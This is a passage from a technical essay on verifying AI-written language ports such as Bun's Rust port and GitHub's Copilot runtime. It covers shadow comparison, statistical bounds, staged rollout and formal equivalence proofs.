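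A difference between JSON libraries shows how hard such a decision can be. A faulty customer program might send the maximum answer length twice in one request, first as 500 and then as 800. Python's standard JSON library silently keeps the last value, while Rust's most popular JSON library normally rejects the request when filling a predefined structure. Rejecting it is arguably better, because the customer's program plainly has a bug, but switching to the port would then break a program that works today.

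Live traffic, unlike bug reports, lets the team count how many customers trigger a known fault. If nobody has sent a duplicated setting for a month, the port can probably reject it from the first day. If forty customers send one every hour, the team can keep the old behaviour for now and write to them. The count doesn't show who relies on the faulty result, though. A customer who receives a slightly wrong token count with every answer may never have looked at it, or may have built an invoicing system on it.

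A long comparison also strengthens the case for fixing some bugs in the original first. Anthropic's Python service kept serving the public for about five months after the comparison began. Leaving a serious bug in place for that long, just to keep the original unchanged for the comparison, would have been unfair to customers. Bugs that are awkward to fix in Python can go on the expected-difference list.

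It also helps to compare the original with itself before blaming the port for a difference. The team sends the same copied requests to two instances of the Python service. Where their responses differ, the port has no single answer to match, perhaps because the response contains a timestamp or depends on which of two tasks finished first. An intermittent fault in the original shows up the same way. Without this step, an agent may spend hours trying to reproduce in Rust something the Python service does only on some runs.

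### How much a clean run proves

After months of fixes, the comparison may run for a long time without a mismatch. How much this proves depends on the number of requests. Let p be the probability that a request drawn at random from future use gives a mismatch. If requests are independent, the probability that n of them all match is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which a clean run becomes so unlikely that it would happen only one time in twenty:

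- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n

| Requests without a mismatch | Upper bound on the mismatch rate | Mismatches this allows in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 3 |

A run of a million requests without a mismatch is consistent with zero mismatches in a busy service's next billion requests, but also with about 3,000. To support a claim of at most one mismatch in a billion, the team would need three billion requests without a mismatch.

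A single mismatch raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the team repairs the fault, the port is a new version and a strict count starts again from zero. The team should also decide on n beforehand, because repeating the run until one has no mismatches, then reporting only that one, would make the port look better than it is. If the true rate is three in a million, each run of a million requests has a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean run in fourteen attempts is better than even.

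The bound covers only differences that the comparison can detect, so it does not cover faults that both versions share or differences in fields that the harness ignores.

### When the bound misleads

Requests to a service, like Bun's assertions, are rarely independent, because one customer's program may send half a million in the same form. The number of different programs therefore matters more than the number of requests. If a million requests from 1,000 programs show no differences between the two versions, that supports an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of programs that would see a difference, assuming those 1,000 are a fair sample of all the programs that will use the service.

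Live traffic can miss failures on rare inputs even when the bound is correct. Suppose one request in a million uses a particular feature, and the port always gets it wrong. A sample of a million requests has a 37% chance of not containing that feature. In that case, the comparison finds no mismatches and the true mismatch rate of one in a million is within the bound, but the feature is broken for the customers who need it. Sampling each feature separately works better. If 3,000 requests for a feature all match, the mismatch rate for that feature is probably below 0.1%, however rarely customers use it. Some inputs occur only on certain dates, such as a leap day or the end of a financial year, and five months of traffic may contain none of them.

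Fuzzing and a review of the unsafe code are better evidence that the port resists attacks than any number of customer requests that get matching responses from the two versions. An attacker who finds one input that makes the port skip a security check can send it as often as they like, however rare it is in ordinary traffic.

Usage also changes while the team is checking the port. Anthropic's traffic grew 1,800-fold in about two and a half years, doubling roughly every three months on average. At that pace it would have more than tripled between April and September. Much of the September traffic may have come from customers and features that the earliest comparisons never included, so older comparisons that found no differences should count for less than recent ones.

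The port itself also changes. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that carries out office tasks for its users. Its team moved the runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using the service, and agents wrote most of the code. On one day in October, nine engineers merged 1,211 changes into the service's main branch. If a port changes at anything like that speed, last week's clean run tested an older version of the program. The team then has to compare traffic continuously and apply 3/n only to the requests since the last change that could have affected the result.

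### Releasing the port in stages

Eventually the port's responses have to go to customers. In a staged release, the team sends the port a small share of real requests, perhaps 1%, watches for problems, and increases the share step by step. If something goes wrong, the team rolls back by sending all requests to the original again.

Sending the port a small share of live orders first limits the harm from a fault that every earlier check missed. If the shop takes 100,000 orders a day and a tenth of the parcels weigh 12 to 19 kg, a full switch to port C would overcharge 10,000 customers on the first day. Sending it 1% of the orders would overcharge about 100. But a smaller share also produces less evidence. If one overcharged customer in fifty complains, the shop receives two complaints a day about overcharging, and it may receive more than that about late deliveries.

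Automatic monitoring also needs enough requests. If the original fails on 0.1% of orders and the port on 0.2%, sending 1% of traffic to the port for a day produces about two failures where the shop would expect one, a difference that could easily be chance. Sending 10% for a week produces about 140 failures where it would expect 70, which is far outside normal variation. Each stage should therefore last long enough to detect a problem of the size the team cares about.

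Shadow traffic and staged release find different faults:

| Fault in the port | Shadow comparison | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| wrong price on a receipt | found quickly | found if a customer complains |
| collapse under full load | missed if the port gets few copies | found as its share grows |
| wrong record written to the database | missed if the harness blocks writes without comparing them | found, perhaps weeks later |
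| same bug as in the original | missed | missed, unless a customer reports it again |

LiteLLM, a gateway that gives programs one interface to many companies' models, is moving cautiously from Python to Rust. According to LiteLLM, an operator can switch on the Rust code for one model at a time. The Python code still checks the caller's identity and chooses where to send the request, and it takes over whenever the Rust code returns an error. Each response from the Rust code carries a marker, so anyone investigating a complaint can see which version produced it.

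Falling back to the original code when the port raises an error protects customers from crashes and refusals, but a wrong answer doesn't raise an error, so port C would never trigger the fallback. The fallback can also hide how unreliable the new code is, because customers see only the successful second attempt. The operator should therefore count how often the fallback runs.

Rolling back is possible only if the original still works with the data the port has written. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) recalls moving a blogging program to a newer framework. Old links had to keep working, and users had to be able to log in with their existing passwords. A rollback has the same requirement in reverse. If a port stores new passwords in a format the original cannot read, everyone who changed a password during the trial is locked out after the rollback.

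Bugs that the port fixes also complicate rollbacks and partial releases. If the shop moves to port B and then rolls back, the price at 20 kg goes from 9 euros to 5 and back to 9. During a partial release, a customer whose orders go to either version at random could see both prices in one afternoon. The team can avoid this by assigning each customer, instead of each request, to one version. It should also be able to roll back without reopening a security hole that the port has closed, which may mean fixing the hole in the old code too.

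### Prisma and Claude Code on the Bun port

Bun's developers do not run their users' programs, so they could not direct a share of those users' traffic to the port. Early adopters ran the port on live traffic instead. Prisma launched its hosting service on the preview version after testing it for two faults that had affected Prisma under Bun's Zig version.

The first was a memory leak. In a container limited to 1 GiB, a short script repeatedly read the same stored file into memory and forced Bun to reclaim unused memory after each read. On the stable Zig release, memory use passed 900 MiB at about the 96th read, and in a longer run it grew until Linux stopped the program. On the Rust preview, memory use peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads. At the old version's pace, that many reads would have needed more than 30 GiB. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, even from a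 few runs.

The second fault affected programs that had been paused. Prisma pauses a customer's program when nobody is using it and resumes it when a request arrives. By then the program's database connections have often died, but the old Bun still counted them as live, so new queries waited indefinitely for a free connection. The Rust version recovered in Prisma's tests. The fault produced no error message, only requests that never finished, so monitoring during a staged release has to count unfinished requests as well as errors.

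Prisma limits its claim to the failures it had encountered. It could launch on a stable version with faults that its customers would run into, maintain its own repaired copy of Bun, or launch on the preview, whose remaining faults nobody knew. It chose the preview for a public beta, in which users expected some problems, and made the service generally available in August. The decision seems sensible for Prisma, but it is narrower evidence about the translation, because the preview could also contain repairs made after the merge and because Prisma was looking for places where the port differed from the original.

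Claude Code provided the larger trial. Willison (2026) notes that version 2.1.181, released on 17 June, was the first to use the port, about five weeks after the merge. It started 10% faster on Linux. Willison found that his copy contained Bun 1.4.0 when the newest public release was 1.3.14. Anthropic owns both products, so it could use the port in Claude Code two months before it gave Bun's other users a stable release. This order was good for those users, because Anthropic, which made the port, was among the first to be affected by its faults.

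Sumner's remark that barely anyone noticed is good evidence against frequent crashes, which programmers report quickly, but weaker evidence against rare or quiet faults. Suppose a fault spoils one session in 10,000, and one affected user in 100 notices and reports it. A million sessions would then produce 100 spoiled sessions and one report. Nobody compared the live results with the Zig version's, so a wrong result that looked normal would have gone unnoticed.

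### GitHub's Copilot runtime

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub moved the program that runs Copilot's agent sessions, tools and model calls from TypeScript to Rust, releasing the port to users piece by piece. The TypeScript and Rust parts worked together in one program through N-API, an interface that lets Node.js call code in other languages. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub replaced the old code in 128 steps, with automated tests and human review, and kept shipping releases throughout.

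If a new release misbehaves under this arrangement, the team has at most a few recent steps to examine, whereas Bun's users received the whole port at once. The 128 steps were still large. They covered more than 800,000 lines, so each averaged over 6,000 lines and would take more than six hours to read at 1,000 lines an hour. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that colleagues reviewed the work, although the publicity credited one engineer, and that no human read all of the Rust.

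The original was also changing during the port. Toub says the rest of the team greatly expanded what the runtime could do in that time, so a new feature, a deliberate fix and a translation mistake could reach users in the same release. Comparing each replaced piece with the version just before the replacement would separate the mistakes from the other changes.

GitHub's runtime can run as a separate program or inside the application that uses it, such as a code editor. Jovanović reports that in GitHub's benchmarks it was 3 to 6 times faster than before as a separate program and 6 to 21 times faster inside the application. When he wrote in October, users had to opt in to the faster mode. That default is cautious, because a crash in a separate program ends one Copilot session, while a crash inside the editor can also lose the user's unsaved work.

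## What formal proof can establish

After three billion matching requests, a team still can't be certain that the port matches the original on requests nobody sent. A formal proof covers every input because it is derived from the code rather than from example runs. Its author writes it in a language precise enough for a program called a proof checker to verify each step. A proof that port A charges the same as the shop's original would apply to every weight.

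A formal proof applies to a mathematical model of what the two programs' instructions do, so it guarantees nothing about behaviour the model omits. For example, if the model has only one thread, the proof does not cover a second thread changing the data while the first is using it.

### Why no procedure can compare every pair of programs

No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. To see why, take any program M and write two functions:

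- f returns 5.
- g runs M, and returns 5 once M has finished.

Suppose f is a function that always returns, and g runs a program M and then returns what f returns. The two are equivalent exactly when M finishes, because otherwise g never returns. A procedure that could tell whether any two programs are equivalent could therefore tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

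Real computers have limited memory, so a team could in principle try every input. But a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to try in practice.

Turing's result rules out a tool that can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. A tool can still decide many useful pairs and return no answer for the rest. A mechanical port is a favourable case, because each function usually has a counterpart that performs the same steps in the same order.

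### Asking a solver for a difference

Symbolic execution runs a program on an unknown value instead of a particular one. Let w be the weight of a parcel, which can be any whole number. At each decision, the tool follows both branches and records the condition for each. The shipping function has two paths in each version, so comparing the original with port C gives four combinations:

| | Port C: w < 12, charges 5 | Port C: w ≥ 12, charges 9 |
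|---|---|---|
| Original: w < 20, charges 5 | same price | different price, for w from 12 to 19 |
| Original: w ≥ 20, charges 9 | impossible | same price |

The tool then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying these conditions, to look for a weight at which the prices differ. For port C the solver might return 15, and for port B it returns 20. For port A, the prices could differ only if w were both below 20 and at least 20. The solver determines that no such weight exists, which proves that port A matches the original at every weight.

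In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) used this method on 115 eBPF programs that language models had translated from C to Rust. eBPF programs are small programs that the Linux kernel loads to filter network traffic or monitor the system. The tool ran both compiled versions symbolically and used a solver to check whether their return values, stored data or output could differ. It proved 109 translations equivalent under conditions that exclude certain faults in the original. For three more, it proved only part of the program equivalent, and the last three were too complex for it to finish.

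These programs suit symbolic execution because the kernel accepts only programs with bounded loops, and because they are short, averaging 175 lines in the largest collection. In other programs, the number of paths quickly becomes too large to explore, since 30 independent yes-or-no decisions produce more than a billion paths.

### Programs with loops

An order at the shop can contain any number of parcels, so the program that adds up the bill needs a loop. Bounded checking covers every possible input, but only up to a chosen number of passes through the loop. Suppose a port stores the number of parcels in a single byte, which wraps around from 255 to 0. An order of 256 parcels would then be treated as empty. A check limited to 14 parcels would cover every combination of weights in orders up to that size but miss this mistake.

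Covering orders of any length takes induction. A relational proof follows both programs at the same time and uses a fact that links them, called an invariant. For the original and port A, the invariant is that both have the same running total after the same number of parcels:

1. Before the first parcel, both totals are 0.
2. If the totals are equal after k parcels, both programs add the same price for the next one, so the totals are equal after k + 1.
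3. The totals are therefore equal for every order.

The proof does not depend on what the prices should be, so it is much easier than proving each program correct separately. For the same reason, it cannot show that both programs overcharge at 20 kg. If the port had been redesigned to add up the heavy parcels first, the running totals would differ partway through and the proof would need a more complicated invariant.

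In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) work through a function that copies a list of numbers, sorts the copy and looks for two equal neighbours. The C version keeps its copy in a plain array, while the Rust version uses a `Vec`, which holds a pointer to the numbers and their count. The proof treats both as the same abstract list. When each version calls its own sorting function, the proof relies only on the result being the same numbers in sorted order. In the final loop, the invariant is that both versions are about to compare the same two neighbours.

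### CompCert and seL4

One way to get a faithful translation is to prove the translator correct. The developers of CompCert, a compiler for C, proved that the machine-level code it generates does only what the C program permits. The proof covers every program that CompCert compiles. The proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Rocq, a language and checker for proofs, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). By 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues had found wrong-code bugs in every other compiler they tested, but none in the verified part of CompCert after about six processor-years of searching.

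The other approach, translation validation, checks each translation without verifying the translator. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved that its C code satisfied a written specification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That proof assumed that the compiler was correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed most of this assumption by proving that the compiled code refined the C. They used an ordinary, unverified compiler and did nearly all of the proving with automated solvers. They left out the assembly routines and the code that controls hardware directly.

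For an AI-written port, only translation validation is available, because nobody can prove that a language model always translates correctly. The same model may also translate the same file differently on another run.

The two seL4 proofs also differ in what they compared. The 2009 proof compared the C code with a specification of what the kernel was supposed to do, so it would have failed if the C code produced a wrong result. The 2013 proof compared two versions of the code. A team that has only the original code, with no specification, can attempt only the second kind of proof.

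### A theorem for an original with known bugs

A team that wants the known bugs fixed needs a theorem with three parts. As before, K is the set of inputs on which the team knows the original to be wrong, S(x) is the set of acceptable results, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the results that the original and the port may give. For every input x:

- outside K, where the original has one defined result: Q(x) = P(x)
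- inside K: R_Q(x) ⊆ S(x)
- outside K, where the original's behaviour is undefined: R_Q(x) ⊆ R_P(x)

Any port satisfies the last part, so the team should replace R_P(x) there with the results it is willing to accept, such as the shop's "too heavy" error above 100 kg. With K = {20 kg}, the solver then looks for a weight other than 20 kg at which the port gives the wrong result, or for a price other than 5 euros at 20 kg.

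Outside K, the original's output is the right answer, but inside K somebody has to write the right answer down in a form the checker can use. For the shop, that is one number. For a bug in Bun, it might be a page of rules about how Node.js treats a closed connection, and any error in those rules would become part of the theorem. If the team leaves out the answers inside K, it could prove the theorem for a port that charges 50 euros at 20 kg. If it treats K as empty, the theorem becomes strict equivalence, and a proof for port A would establish that the port overcharges at 20 kg exactly as the original did.

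Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easier to produce. They work for a company that sells help with this kind of work, but the shop example supports their claim, because the proof is trivial once somebody has settled on 5 euros.

Dasu and colleagues had no specifications for their programs, so they excluded certain faults from the comparison. One C program used an 84-byte record to report each command a user typed. It never cleared the record first, so after a short command the remaining bytes exposed kernel memory. The Rust version has to fill in the whole record. The theorem assumes that uninitialised memory reads as zero, and under that assumption the two versions agree. It also assumes that every call to the kernel succeeds. This lets the Rust version handle a failure that the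 C version ignored, but the theorem does not cover what the port does after a failure. Other checks required the port to handle such failures but did not prove that it handled them well.

Such assumptions don't remove faults that affect ordinary inputs. Two of the C programs passed the size of a pointer (8 bytes) instead of the size of a name (16 bytes), so they cut long names short. The correct Rust version therefore behaves differently. Dasu and colleagues say that the only way to claim equivalence in such a case is to fix the C before comparing.

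When the solver finds a difference, a language model judges whether the C or the Rust is at fault, and a developer reviews any claim of a bug in the C. The process found nine bugs in the C programs, and developers had fixed eight of them by the time of writing.

### Proofs written by language models

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects bad ones. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the model just has to try again. But the statement being proved needs protection, just as tests do. Kim and colleagues let their agent edit only its own proof files, and their tool checks that the agent has not added assumptions.

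Their tool, R2C2, compiles the C and Rust versions to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both languages use. An agent then proves in Rocq that the Rust refines the C. Kim and colleagues tried it on 519 C programs that a language model had translated into safe Rust:

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| proved | 486 |
| real mistranslation found | 3 |
| difference reported, but the translation was acceptable | 23 |
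| no result, because of an unsupported feature | 7 |

The programs average only 13.3 lines, and the longest has 154. A proof or counterexample took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, but a program with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44.

One of the mistranslations shows what a proof adds. The C program stored the length of a text in a 32-bit number. For a text of 2³² + 3 characters, the number wrapped around to 3, so the program processed three characters and continued. The Rust version also allocated space for three characters, but then went through the entire text and stopped with an error. Ordinary tests would miss this difference because they don't include a four-gigabyte string of digits. The other two mistranslations concern running out of memory, where the C version received a null pointer and the Rust version stopped. Kim and colleagues accept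 that a team might be happy with that change.

The 23 false alarms came from undefined behaviour. In most of them, a calculation in the C program overflowed. C doesn't define the result of such an overflow, but the compiled code produced a definite one, and R2C2 compared the Rust with that.

An older tool, VERT, did much worse on the same translations, following loops for at most 14 passes in this trial. It reported counterexamples for 120 of the programs that R2C2 proved, and none was genuine. In 65 cases it used impossible inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. In another 32 it required equal results where the C program's behaviour was undefined and refinement was the right test.

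R2C2's guarantee depends on several assumptions. Kim and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of the library functions that the programs call, including 49 from Rust, and the proofs assume these descriptions are correct. The proofs also assume that the translation contains no unsafe code, which is true of few large ports. The model runs one function from start to finish while nothing else accesses its memory, so it does not cover threads. People chose which inputs count as valid, and an agent decided which argument in C corresponds to which in Rust. Even if nobody reads the proof, somebody should read these choices, because they are part of the theorem.

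To try something larger, Kim and colleagues formally verified a translation of the reference code for QOI, an image format. The code has 312 lines and reads and writes files. The proof for reading an image took 12.6 hours, and the proof for writing one took 7. Their simple model of files omits buffering, so a port that read the same data in fewer, larger pieces could fail the comparison.

### Proofs of memory safety

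Most of the large projects prove that the code never commits a memory fault, which is a narrower claim than equivalence. In November 2024 the Rust Foundation and Amazon's cloud division launched a contest to verify Rust's standard library. Ports depend heavily on this library, and much of it contains unsafe code. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* puts its size at roughly 34,000 functions, with a new release every six weeks.

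Working mostly by hand, contestants first wrote 725 harnesses and more than 50 proofs of another kind. A harness is a small program that calls a function with unknown inputs so that a tool can check the function. Progress levelled off around October 2025. Amazon's engineers then built a tool that generates harnesses automatically. It produced 16,748, and 11,970 of them passed checks for faults such as out-of-bounds access, dangling pointers and uninitialised memory. If each harness covers a different function, that is about 35% of the library. The Rust Foundation cautions that these results are not all equally strong evidence.

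The contest complements a proof like R2C2's but does not replace the proof's assumptions. A sorting function that never accesses the wrong memory could still return the numbers in the wrong order.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 functions that fuzzers already used as starting points, and show that for any input under 64 MB the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory fault or a failed assertion. The title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their length.

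These proofs cover far more inputs than crash fuzzing can, but port C would still pass. For a port, it is more useful that the proofs are about machine code. Ordinary Rust, unsafe Rust and C++ all compile to machine code, so a proof at that level covers all three.

Proofs about machine code apply only to the machine they model. Anthropic's proofs assume a RISC-V processor and a simple C library, whereas most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a more complicated C library. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports that the function that compares two strings has 14 instructions in the simple library, but 316, including 45 jumps, in the x86 version that Leip's team had to deal with. The team proved how one complete x86 program behaves from launch to exit, but only for a single thread on a particular processor with no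 outside interference.

Code that people call verified can still have bugs, either outside the part the theorem covers or in the theorem's assumptions. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography. The two companies are in an open dispute, so each bug is worth checking against what Cryspen claimed to have proved. A team that announces a proof about its port should publish the theorem and its assumptions with the announcement.

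### How much of Bun a proof could cover

Cost may not be the main obstacle. Kim and colleagues spent about 22 cents per line of C. At that rate, proofs for all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig would cost around $117,000, less than the port itself cost. This estimate is surely too low, because proofs are harder for long programs than for short ones. The QOI proofs took about twice as long per line. Still, a large company could afford ten times that amount.

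Building the model would be much harder. Zig's release builds can go through LLVM IR, so a method like R2C2's could in principle compare them with the Rust. But Bun constantly calls JavaScriptCore, and a proof would need a trustworthy description of that engine. Bun also runs its users' JavaScript in the middle of its own functions, so the proof would have to allow for anything that code might do. A proof that assumed well-behaved JavaScript would have missed the fault in the 23 places where the compiled port used an old value. The proof would also have to cover every possible order of events across threads. Researchers have proved properties of small concurrent kernels, but those results don't show that the same is feasible for a runtime with thousands of unsafe blocks.

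The theorem can fail to match what users see because of a detail as small as stack size. In many models, a program has unlimited stack. The Zig and Rust TOML parsers could be equivalent in such a model on the file with 25,000 nested tables, although on a real computer one reported an error and the other didn't.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats verifying more than a million lines of code as high-risk, and verifying codebases under 200,000 lines as lower-risk but still resource-intensive. Bun's port has more than a million lines, and proving equivalence is harder than proving the absence of crashes. Proving the whole port equivalent is therefore not realistic for a team that wants to release it this year.

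Formal proof is feasible for parts of Bun. The best candidates take some data, return a result and do little else, such as parsers, which turn text into a structure, and codecs, which convert data between two formats, as QOI does. Both often handle files from untrusted sources, where the rare inputs that live traffic misses matter most. Codecs have a further advantage when the original has bugs, because a team can prove that decoding an encoded image gives back the same image, a requirement that doesn't come from the original's code.

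Formal proof also suits data structures. For Bun's list of filenames, the team could have tried to prove that the port accepts a new name whenever the original does. The proof would have failed because the port's blocks held 64 names instead of 2,048. Bounded checking would have missed this unless its limit exceeded 270,272 names. A check limited to files of a few bytes would have caught the UTF-16 fault if the model showed the library function stopping on an odd length. A proof would catch the assertion that added a file only if it compared release builds, because the debug builds behaved alike.

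Proof could also help with the planned rewrite of Bun's Rust in a more natural style, because both versions will be in the same language. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes tools that automatically prove that code is equivalent before and after such changes. They translate Rust into a simpler mathematical language in which, for many programs, the proof doesn't have to deal with pointers. This relies on Rust's ownership rules, so the tools would be most useful in the parts of Bun where the team has already removed the unsafe code.
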